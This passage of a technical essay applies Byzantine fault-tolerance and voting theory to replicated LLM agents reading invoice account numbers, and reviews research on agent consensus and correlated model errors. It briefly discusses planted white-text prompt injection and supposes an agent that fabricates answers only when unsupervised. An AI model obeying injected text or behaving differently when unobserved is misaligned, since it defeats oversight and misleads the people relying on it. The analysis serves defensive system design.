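In the models so far, chance has decided where faults occur. With short-circuit errors, the adversary decides that too, but has less control over the effects. A short-circuited gate outputs one of its own inputs, and the adversary picks which. *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas* (Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues, 2018) introduces the idea with a puzzle in which somebody has mixed a few AND gates into a box of OR gates, and nobody can tell them apart. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate if at least one is, so a mix-up matters only when the two inputs differ.

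The adversary may short-circuit up to a fixed fraction of the gates on each path from input to output. In 2012 Kalai, Lewko and Rao showed how to build formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other, that tolerate any fraction below 1/6. Braverman and colleagues raised this to any fraction below 1/5, and proved that some formulas cannot tolerate 1/5 unless they grow exponentially in size. These results involve no probabilities, because the output is right for every pattern of faults within the limit.

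In von Neumann's model, the last gate limits the reliability of the whole circuit. *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits* (Haeupler and Resch, 2018) explains that theorists wanted a model without this limit. A short-circuited last gate does no harm if its inputs agree.

A similar restriction would help a system in which a language model makes the final choice. Suppose three replicas each read the account number from an invoice, a fourth model chooses among their answers by majority, and each of the four has an independent 1% chance of a fault. If the fourth model writes out the number, a fault can make it write a wrong one even when all three replicas are right, and the system's error rate is about 1%. If the software only lets the fourth model select one of the three answers, it can add an error only when they disagree. The error rate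 is then about 0.06%, even if every faulty choice is the worst one available.

### Applying the condition to the four invoice errors

A threshold theorem can hold even when the adversary is malicious. Toom's grid keeps its bit even though the adversary can see the future and controls every faulty cell. The guarantee fails when the error probability is too high in some state or on some input. When software counts a majority vote, "too high" means above one half, and in the worst cases the probability is close to 1. Each of the four possible causes of the wrong record ending in 74 can therefore be judged by how likely a replica is to make that error on that invoice, given everything that has happened so far.

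Swapped digits meet the condition if they are unlikely on every invoice. In the earlier batch, 25 invoices each had a 40% chance of error, so ε is 40% rather than the average of 1%. Voting with enough replicas would work equally well on that batch if a saboteur chose which digits each random slip affected.

The misread bank format violates the condition even though nobody intends harm, because every replica errs on that bank's invoices with a probability close to 1. The guarantee can still hold for other banks' invoices, but a company that doesn't know about the format can't tell which records the guarantee covers.

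Whether voting helps against the planted white text depends on how often the agent obeys it. If each replica independently obeyed 10% of the time, a vote of three would let the false number through 2.8% of the time, and more replicas would reduce that further. If each obeyed 90% of the time, the vote would let it through 97.2% of the time, which is worse than using a single agent. An attacker who can test different wordings will look for one that the agent nearly always obeys.

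An agent's aim affects the vote only through the error probabilities it produces. If each replica independently invents an ending for a random 5% of blurred scans and marks the rest as unreadable, the vote will nearly always mark a blurred scan as unreadable. If all the replicas invent an ending for every blurred scan, the vote confirms any ending that most of them share. The agent might also invent endings only when nobody is checking its log, in which case supervised tests would find a low error rate that doesn't apply to unsupervised work.

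## Byzantine faults: a limited number of components that may do anything

In von Neumann's model and most later models, components fail at random. The Byzantine model instead assumes that at most f replicas are faulty, and that an adversary chooses which ones and controls everything they do. A guarantee under this model holds whatever the adversary does, so it doesn't depend on an error rate or on faults being independent.

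*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) introduced the problem for computers that must agree on, say, the time or a sensor reading. Each computer sends its own value to the others. A working computer correctly reports its own value and the values it has received, but a faulty one may send false values, send nothing, or send different values to different computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its name, describing the computers as generals camped around an enemy city, some of whom are traitors.

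The 1982 paper reduces the problem to one commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All honest lieutenants follow the same order.
- If the commander is honest, they follow the order that the commander sent.

Replicas of the invoice agent can use such a solution by taking turns as commander. Each reports the account number it read, and all the honest replicas end up with the same list of reports. If they then apply the same rule to it, such as taking the majority, they get the same result.

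A component can behave this way without malice. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty input device that sends a weak signal down a wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Similarly, if two agents ask a third for the account number in separate calls, random sampling may lead it to give one agent a number ending in 47 and the other a number ending in 74.

### Why three replicas cannot tolerate one traitor

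Before Pease and colleagues published their result, engineers generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them. Three replicas are enough if a trustworthy program counts their votes. But suppose there is no such program, and replicas A, B and C have to agree by sending each other messages.

Assume that some procedure lets them do this with one traitor among them, and consider how A and B decide what C has read:

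- B is the traitor, and the honest C has read 47. The procedure must make A record 47 for C.
- A is the traitor, and the honest C has read 74. The procedure must make B record 74 for C.
- C is the traitor. It sends A the messages of an honest replica that has read 47, and sends B those of an honest replica that has read 74.

When B is the traitor, it can send A what an honest B would send if C were the traitor. A then receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to record 47 in both. Likewise, B cannot tell whether A or C is the traitor, so it has to record 74 in both cases. So when C is the traitor, the two honest replicas record different numbers, which the procedure was supposed to prevent.

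Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because the proof by Pease and colleagues allows any number of rounds. They construct the three cases message by message. This detail matters because Lamport and colleagues warn that they have seen equally plausible informal "proofs" of false results in this area.

The result extends to larger groups. If 3f replicas could tolerate f traitors, three computers could each simulate f of the replicas. One faulty computer would then amount to f traitors, so the three computers could tolerate it, which is impossible. Even approximate agreement, such as generals attacking within ten minutes of one another, requires more than two thirds of the generals to be honest.

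### How four replicas manage it

With four replicas, two rounds of messages are enough. Each replica sends its number to the other three and then passes on what it heard from each of them. Each replica then has one direct report and two relayed reports of every other replica's number. It records the value that appears in at least two of these reports, or "none" if all three differ.

Suppose D is the traitor. B hears A's number from A and again from C, so D's false report of it loses two to one. D can also lie about its own number, for example by sending A 47, B 74 and C 11. After the second round, A, B and C all hold the same three reports and record "none". If D sends 47 to two of them, all three record 47. D can therefore affect what the others record as its number, but they will all record the same thing.

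This method needs many more messages as f grows. It takes f + 1 rounds, and for a single commander's value the last round takes 6 messages with four replicas, 120 with seven and 3,024 with ten. Later protocols, such as Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), which Castro and Liskov published in 1999, need far fewer messages. They rely on a quorum, the number of matching votes a decision needs to count.

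With 3f + 1 replicas, the quorum is 2f + 1. Any two quorums then have at least this many members in common:

$$(2f+1)+(2f+1)-(3f+1)=f+1$$

At most f of these can be traitors, so at least one is honest. An honest replica votes for only one number per invoice, so 47 and 74 cannot both get a quorum. The guarantee that the system never makes conflicting decisions is a safety property.

The quorum can't be larger than 2f + 1, because the f traitors may never vote and the other 2f + 1 replicas must be able to decide without them. Otherwise the system might never make a decision, which would violate the property called liveness. For safety, any two quorums must also share at least one honest replica. With only 3f replicas, no quorum size meets both requirements.

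### When fewer replicas are enough

In the proof for three replicas, C sends A and B different messages, and neither can prove to the other what C sent. Systems that prevent this need fewer replicas.

The simplest way to handle Byzantine faults is to have one trustworthy program count the votes. A faulty replica then sends its vote only to that program, so it can't send conflicting votes to different recipients, and 2f + 1 replicas are enough for a majority vote to tolerate f faulty ones.

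Another way is to use signatures, codes that only the sender can produce but anyone can check, so a traitor can't misreport what an honest replica said. If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for another, the two can exchange the orders, see that the commander lied, and follow the same default. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures, all honest generals end up with the same orders, however many traitors there are. For a majority vote, the honest generals must also outnumber the traitors, which again requires 2f + 1 in total.

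But signatures reduce the number of replicas needed only if there is a known limit on how long messages take. Without that limit, A cannot tell whether B is slow or has crashed, so at some point it must decide without B. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) uses this to show that 3f + 1 replicas are still needed when delays are unknown, even with signatures. While messages between A and B are delayed, C signs one number for A and another for B, and both decide before they can compare the signatures.

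If replicas can only crash, 2f + 1 are enough even with unknown delays. With 2f, each half of the replicas might receive no messages from the other half, treat it as crashed, and decide separately. If delays are known, a missing message proves that a replica has crashed, so f + 1 replicas are enough, as with the two units in Powell's example.

| What faulty replicas may do | Message delays | Minimum replicas | Minimum for f = 1 |
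|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, with unsigned messages | Known or unknown | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Anything, with signed messages | Unknown | 3f + 1 | 4 |
| Anything, with signed messages and a majority vote | Known | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Anything, but a trusted program counts the votes | Known or unknown | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Crash | Unknown | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Crash | Known | f + 1 | 2 |

Real systems may have several kinds of fault at once. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli divide faulty replicas into three classes. Deceitful replicas send conflicting messages to make the others disagree, but otherwise follow the protocol. Benign replicas may crash or send outdated messages, but never send conflicting messages that could cause disagreement. Byzantine replicas may do anything.

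Suppose a system has n replicas, of which t are Byzantine, d deceitful and q benign, and a decision needs h votes. The Byzantine and benign replicas may not vote, so liveness requires h ≤ n − t − q. For safety, count the votes available for two conflicting decisions. The Byzantine and deceitful replicas can vote for both and everyone else for only one, which makes n + t + d votes. Two decisions would need 2h, so 2h must be larger than n + t + d. Some h satisfies both conditions only if

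$$n > 3t + d + 2q$$

The deceitful replicas don't count against liveness because messages are signed. Two conflicting messages signed by the same replica prove that it is faulty, and the others exclude it and continue. With ten replicas and a threshold of seven votes, the system can tolerate either three Byzantine replicas or six faulty ones, of which three are deceitful and three benign.

If replicas may disagree temporarily but must eventually agree, the requirement falls to n > 2t + d + q. Temporary disagreement might be acceptable for a shared document, but not for an irreversible payment.

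### Agreement is not correctness

These theorems guarantee that honest replicas agree, but do not by themselves guarantee that they are right. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms only ensure that all honest processors use the same ones. Majority voting then gives the right output if the honest processors all compute the same correct function of that input. Four replicas that all misread one bank's format in the same way would follow the protocol and agree on the wrong number.

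Language models may also violate the assumption that honest replicas compute the same function. A conventional replicated database is deterministic, so honest copies that start in the same state and receive the same command give the same response, but two honest runs of an agent may give different ones. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a network on which agents buy services from each other, considers checking a service by running it again. An exact comparison can fail because an honest second run of a language model can produce different text. The design therefore relies on payments and reputation to deter fraud by services that use language models.

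Once software has removed spaces and hyphens, it can easily check whether two eight-digit account numbers are identical. Exact comparison doesn't suit a paragraph explaining a disputed invoice, because two honest replicas could each write a good explanation and their votes still wouldn't match.

If a replica swaps two digits in an invoice's account number, it counts towards f for that invoice, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

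### Where the number f comes from

The theorems assume that at most f replicas are faulty. A designer who picks f = 1 is assuming that two replicas won't fail on the same invoice, and can justify that only with a model of how likely faults are.

Suppose each replica independently has a 5% chance of a fault on each invoice. The chance that more than one of four replicas is faulty is

$$1 - 0.95^4 - 4(0.05)(0.95^3) \approx 1.4\%$$

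With three replicas and a trusted program counting the votes, the chance of more than one fault is only 0.7%. As in Powell's example, a fourth replica makes it more likely that the guarantee won't apply. The same is true of larger groups.

| f | Replicas without a trusted counter | Chance of more than f faults | Replicas with a trusted counter | Chance of more than f faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
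| 1 | 4 | 1.4% | 3 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 7 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.1% | 7 | 0.02% |

More than f faults don't always cause a wrong decision. Two faulty replicas out of four might give different wrong numbers, and the system would then fail to decide. But the proof no longer rules out a wrong decision.

For large groups, adding replicas reduces the risk only if the error rate is below one third, or below one half if a trusted program counts the votes. Error rates on difficult inputs can exceed one third. On the 25 invoices in the earlier batch where each replica errs 40% of the time, more than one of four replicas is faulty 52% of the time, and more than three of ten are faulty 62% of the time.

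All these figures assume that the replicas don't share a cause of error.

### A proposal to run AI systems this way

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose applying this theory to AI systems in general. Instead of relying on a single model, a system would give each input to 3f + 1 AI modules, isolate them from each other, and act only on an output that a quorum supports. One module in four could then malfunction or behave maliciously without its output taking effect. A supervisor could restart or replace a module that the others repeatedly outvote. As a precedent they cite the Space Shuttle, which ran four redundant computers in step, with a fifth, independent one as a backup.

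For the most demanding uses they recommend PBFT. One module acts as leader and proposes an output. Each module sends the others a report of the proposal it received and waits for 2f + 1 matching reports, so a faulty leader can't get different modules to accept different proposals. Each module then announces that it is ready to commit, and acts once 2f + 1 modules have announced this. If the leader fails, another takes over, and the second round of messages ensures that the new leader can't overturn an output that a module has already acted on.

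In ordinary PBFT, the leader proposes only the order of requests, and each replica computes the result itself. Here the leader proposes the result, so the other modules have to decide whether it is good enough. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) object that a quorum may then approve a leader's mediocre answer when another agent has a better one.

The proposal also misstates how many modules must approve or be correct. In an example with five modules and f = 1, it suggests that a robot could act once "3 (or 4)" of them approve. Three approvals are too few because two groups of three may share only one member, and if that member is faulty, it can approve two conflicting commands. Four are enough because any two groups of four share at least three members. deVadoss and Artzt also write that "agreement on a correct outcome" is assured as long as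 most modules are correct. Without a trusted counter, agreement requires more than two thirds of the modules to be non-faulty, and whether the outcome is correct depends on what those modules compute.

A harder problem is that non-faulty modules can disagree. deVadoss and Artzt sensibly recommend varying the modules' design, training data and suppliers so that they don't all make the same mistake, but the more the modules differ, the more often non-faulty ones will give different answers. In a self-driving car, three modules might vote to continue and two to brake without any of them being faulty. No output would then have the four votes it needs, and the car would have to fall back on some default action. If four modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, the car will drive on, whichever classification is correct.

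They leave open whether a separate program should count the votes or the modules should count them among themselves. For f = 1, three modules are enough if the company has a separate program it can trust to count. A company that already trusts its payments software would therefore do better with three invoice agents than with four. The fourth is worth having when nobody can be trusted to count, for instance if several companies each run their own agent and must all act on the same result.

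### Agents that negotiate an agreement

A protocol like PBFT is a precise set of instructions that ordinary code can follow. Several research groups have instead asked language models to reach agreement through discussion, with no fixed rule for changing their answers. The theorems guarantee only that a working procedure exists, not that agents will find it.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. A game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents succeeded if all the honest ones held the same number and at least one of them had started with it. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

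Without any traitors, the agents succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 games. Most failures were of liveness, meaning that the agents ran out of time rather than settling on a bad number. The models were small. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67% of its games and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 16%. Groups of four did better than groups of 16. Even with no traitors present, mentioning in the prompt that there might be some reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75% to 59%.

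Adding one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones made success even rarer, again mostly because the agents failed to agree in time. However, the experiment did not allow the Byzantine agents to send different messages to different agents, which is the behaviour that makes 3f + 1 replicas necessary.

Without traitors, a few lines of code would solve the problem in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed. With traitors who can't send conflicting messages, the same rule would still make the honest agents agree, though perhaps on a traitor's number. The low success rates therefore reflect how these models negotiate, not a theoretical limit.

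Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a similar gap with 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. In theory, 17 agents can tolerate up to five traitors. When two traitors joined them, the honest agents agreed in eight of ten games at a low temperature and in none of ten at a higher one. More rounds didn't reliably help.

The researchers then added a simple program that sorted the latest proposals before each agent saw them and removed as many from each end as there were traitors. With two traitors, the agents now agreed in all ten games at each of the three temperatures tested. This result overstates how well the filter defends against traitors, because these traitors were told to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a traitor who stayed within the range of honest proposals could evade it. Part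 of the benefit was also unrelated to traitors. In games without any, removing six proposals from each end raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, presumably because the agents saw a narrower range of numbers.

Stronger models are better at reaching agreement. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller et al., 2025) placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours, and asked them to all choose the same value, 0 or 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, while Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, succeeded 67% of the time. This task is easier than agreeing on one of 51 numbers, and there were no traitors. But both successful models date from 2025 and are now far behind the frontier, so the 41.6% figure is a poor guide to how well current agents can agree among themselves. Measuring how well they cope with Byzantine faults would require a test with traitors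 who send conflicting messages.

Other experiments measure how much a faulty agent harms a team on ordinary work. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues introduced mistakes into agents' messages. Teams in which one agent directed two others lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. Adding an agent to review messages corrected up to 96.4% of the errors. The losses are averages from artificial mistakes, and a reviewer that an adversary controls could do more harm than good.

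### Weighing answers by confidence or quality

Several schemes try to improve on one vote per agent by giving better answers more weight. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system, CP-WBFT, works with six faulty agents out of seven. Each answer carries a confidence score. Agents adopt answers from more confident neighbours, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

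This doesn't contradict the bound of 3f + 1, because the faulty agents did not behave arbitrarily. They were weaker models that were often right. In the mathematics test where agents stated their own confidence, between 59% and 70% of all initial answers were correct, depending on the network, even though six of the seven agents counted as faulty. The researchers had also selected the ten questions for each task to separate strong models from weak ones. In another version, a small classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activity and picked out the one correct agent every time. The classifier had been trained on examples of right and wrong answers, so it acted as a trusted component that no faulty agent in the experiment could influence.

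An agent can lie about its own confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests this with four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries that give a weak model's answers and claim complete confidence. The honest agents solved every problem in a set of competition mathematics before communicating, but only 10% after exchanging answers under CP-WBFT.

The paper's own method ignores what agents claim about themselves. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three that score below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. After six rounds, the honest agents were right 93% of the time, which is far better than 10% but worse than the 100% they started with. Four of the seven initial answers to each problem were correct, so a program that picked the most common one would have got every problem right. It would have needed seven model calls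 per problem, compared with 91 for six rounds of scoring and revising.

Discussion can still help weaker agents. In another of the paper's tests, the weak honest agents' accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 43% to 60%. But when most agents are already right, discussion gives the traitors a chance to mislead the others that they wouldn't have if the answers were simply counted.

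Jo and Park use separate agents to produce answers and to judge them. Several evaluators score every answer on five criteria, and a program combines their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores have little effect on it. In one example with eight honest evaluators, the system chose a correct answer until the number of traitors among the evaluators reached seven, when it chose the traitors' answer. The honest evaluators were still a majority, eight out of 15, but they disagreed with each other, which let the traitors change the result. Even without interference, the honest evaluators ranked one wrong answer above several correct ones.

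### Letting ordinary code run the protocol

An agent's part in a vote can be limited to reading the invoice and returning an account number. Ordinary code in the harness then signs the number, sends the same message to every other replica, counts the votes and applies the quorum rule. The proofs apply to that code, and because the agents don't discuss the vote, the model can't stall a discussion or be persuaded by a traitor.

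A model that only supplies a number can supply a wrong one, but it can't send 47 to one replica and 74 to another. If the surrounding code and the machine it runs on are trustworthy, 2f + 1 replicas and a majority vote are enough. The full Byzantine bound matters if an attacker might take over a machine, if the agents belong to parties who don't trust each other, or if an agent's tools let it alter its own harness.

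Agents can also write the protocol code. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent designed, programmed and tested a new protocol for keeping replicas of a database consistent. The work took about 24 hours and cost about $200. The agent also produced a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that the protocol as modelled is safe. The same approach uncovered four previously unreported safety flaws in protocols that human experts had published.

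The proof covers safety but not liveness, and an agent without this specialised support had trouble with liveness. Given existing code and 20 rounds to improve it, a general coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol produced a series of versions that could stop serving users even while most replicas were working. The cause was ordinary programming defects, such as mishandled connections. Engineers can find and fix such defects by testing the code before it handles any invoices, but they can't do that for a negotiation that the agents make up afresh each time.

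## Systematic errors that agents share

Even thoroughly tested voting code lets through an error that all the replicas share, such as the misread bank format. Asking the same model again won't help if it always misreads the format, nor will adding other companies' models if they misread it too. A model can make the same error every time even if no other model makes it, so researchers have measured consistency within a model and agreement between models in separate experiments.

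### Errors that one model repeats

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent from one attempt to the next. Their wider interest was in whether powerful models will fail by accident or by coherently pursuing a wrong goal. They used a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

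An average of two account numbers is meaningless, so the calculation uses probabilities. Suppose an account number ends in 47, and the model writes 74 with probability q and 47 otherwise. We represent 47 as the pair (1, 0) and 74 as (0, 1), so the average answer is (1 − q, q). Its squared distance from the right answer is 2q², which is the bias term. The average squared distance of single answers from (1 − q, q) is 2q(1 − q), which is the variance. The two add up to 2q, so the share that comes from variance is 1 − q. This calculation uses the Brier score. The paper's main results use a different measure of distance between probabilities, but the researchers found qualitatively similar results with both.

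The model's error-incoherence on a bank's invoices is 0% if it misreads the bank's format every time, and 99% if it swaps the digits 1% of the time. The measure also distinguishes the five batches of invoices compared earlier, where a single agent averaged ten errors in each batch. Error-incoherence is 99% in the batch where every invoice had a 1% risk, then 90%, 60% and 33% in the next three, and 0% in the batch where the agent always misread the same ten invoices.

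Voting can fail even when error-incoherence is fairly high. It is 45% in the earlier example, where a model gave the misread number 55% of the time and a large vote almost always chose that number.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system should behave. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, using a different random seed each time. On the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

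Error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer on average, and in the software task it rose with the number of actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

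Longer reasoning doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They also averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias, the model's consistent error, stayed the same.

### What the measure leaves out

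Error-incoherence is the random share of an agent's error, so it doesn't measure how much error there is. An agent that makes one random slip and one consistent misreading per 1,000 invoices has an error-incoherence of about one half, and so does an agent that makes twenty of each. The share can also rise as a model improves, if its consistent errors fall faster than its random ones.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that a model with very little variance and even less bias would count as highly incoherent. RobertM also argued that readers would mistake this technical sense for the ordinary one, and that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that parts of Anthropic's blog post about it were sloppy. The revised post makes clear that the measure concerns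 only the relative contribution of variance. Sohl-Dickstein maintained that larger models do not consistently make less incoherent errors, and that the link between incoherence and length is very robust.

RobertM did not dispute that longer attempts vary more, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the cause. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the answers, while longer arguments can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests another cause, that agents lose track of early instructions during long tasks. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results. Whatever the cause, the correlation is useful to a company that only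 wants to know where a second attempt might differ from the first.

None of these experiments shows whether different models share an error, because they measure each model's bias from its own answers alone. A model that always moves the last digit has an error-incoherence of 0 on that invoice, whether or not other models do the same.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers encountered shared errors in ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs developed separately in this way don't necessarily fail independently.

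Imagine a large population of programmers, any of whom could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would get x wrong. If a company picks two programmers at random, their programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arrive in use gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=\mathbb E[\theta^2]=(\mathbb E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

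The first term on the right is the value expected if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty between inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if no program was copied from another.

The extra term can easily be the larger one. Suppose a batch of 1,000 invoices contains 100 hard ones, each of which 10% of programs process incorrectly, and every program processes the other 900 correctly. An average program then gets 1% of the batch wrong. If two programs failed independently at that rate, both would fail on 1 invoice in 10,000. Because all the failures fall on the same 100 invoices, two programs picked at random both fail on an average of 1 in 1,000.

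The same reasoning gives the failure probability of a majority vote among an odd number N of programs:

$$P_N=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\,\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k}\right]$$

As N grows, the sum tends to 0 for inputs that fewer than half of the programmers get wrong, and to 1 for inputs that more than half get wrong. Because the chance of a joint error varies from input to input, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe such a system. In the earlier calculation for five agents, for example, two kinds of dependence with the same correlation gave different failure rates.

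Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs developed in different ways. If one program comes from population A and the other from population B, the extra term becomes the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. This is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both populations, but it can also be zero or negative. Two models from different companies could therefore fail together less often than independent ones if each is strong where the other is weak. The theory can't predict whether real models differ in this way.

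### Twenty-seven students and 48 coding agents

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

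Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

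*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used the original specification and five coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, with a range of models. Each combination of tool and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in total. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million tests.

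At least two programs failed on each of 429 tests, compared with about 115 tests expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the dependence, because one very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected overlap. Among the 17 Rust programs, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence.

Most of the shared failures came from a geometry mistake. Part of the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program can wrongly report that they don't fit. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several coding tools, though none of the Codex programs that entered the experiment failed.

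A few other failures came from an ambiguous specification, which could be read as calling for either of two ways to measure an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ near a threshold. A vague instruction to the invoice agents would likewise reach every replica, whichever company made the model.

Ron and colleagues then took majority votes in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They call this the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, a large part of the fall comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so the gain for a typical program was much smaller. Voting also raised the proportion with no failures, from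 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

The remaining failures show how a shared mistake limits how much voting helps. The published counts are consistent with 18 programs all failing the same 419 tests. A group of three fails all of these tests if it includes at least two of the 18, and about 31% of groups do. Votes among more programs would have done better, because most programs did not make the mistake. A vote among all 48 would never have failed, since 27 were right on every test.

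The experiment used one specification and one program from each combination of tool, model and language. Its test problem has been in print since the 1980s, so the models may have seen discussions of it during training. A different problem could easily produce much more or much less shared error.

### How much error different models share

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a much wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest-style tasks in five languages, and the researchers simulated majority votes among the results. They measured the benefit of voting as a fraction of what independence would have given:

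$$\frac{\text{reliability of the vote}-\text{average reliability of its members}}{\text{reliability under independence}-\text{average reliability of its members}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that voting worked as well as it would with independent errors, and a value of 0 would mean that it didn't help. The result was 0.43 for votes among three programs and 0.44 among five. When all the programs came from the same model, it was below 0.3. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five, whereas independent errors would have raised it to roughly 0.95. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

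The independence baseline treats every test as equally hard, though the researchers separated ordinary tests from edge cases in part of their analysis. Under Eckhardt and Lee's formula, uneven difficulty alone would keep the measured benefit below 1. But the researchers also inspected the faulty programs and found that even those that failed in different patterns often had the same underlying fault.

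Two wrong replicas out of three can send a payment to the wrong account only if they give the same wrong number.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer in two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, covering 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In the second, covering 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more than others. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, underlying design. A company that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

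These rates probably don't apply to account numbers. A multiple-choice test offers every model the same few wrong answers, and the test's author may have written one of them to be tempting. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error, because they would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found another effect of the test format. Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended heavily on one small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. Little of the pattern remained when Ali moved the answers to different letters and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every arrangement. Shared gaps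 in knowledge therefore aren't the only possible explanation for a pattern in the errors, though this doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, who measured agreement on particular wrong answers.

Ali also found a source of dependence that is easy to remove. When all the questions in one pass shared a random seed, or shared the same worked examples in the prompt, a single model got some groups of questions right or wrong together. When each question had its own seed, Ali detected no pattern across questions.

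### When the best model beats the vote

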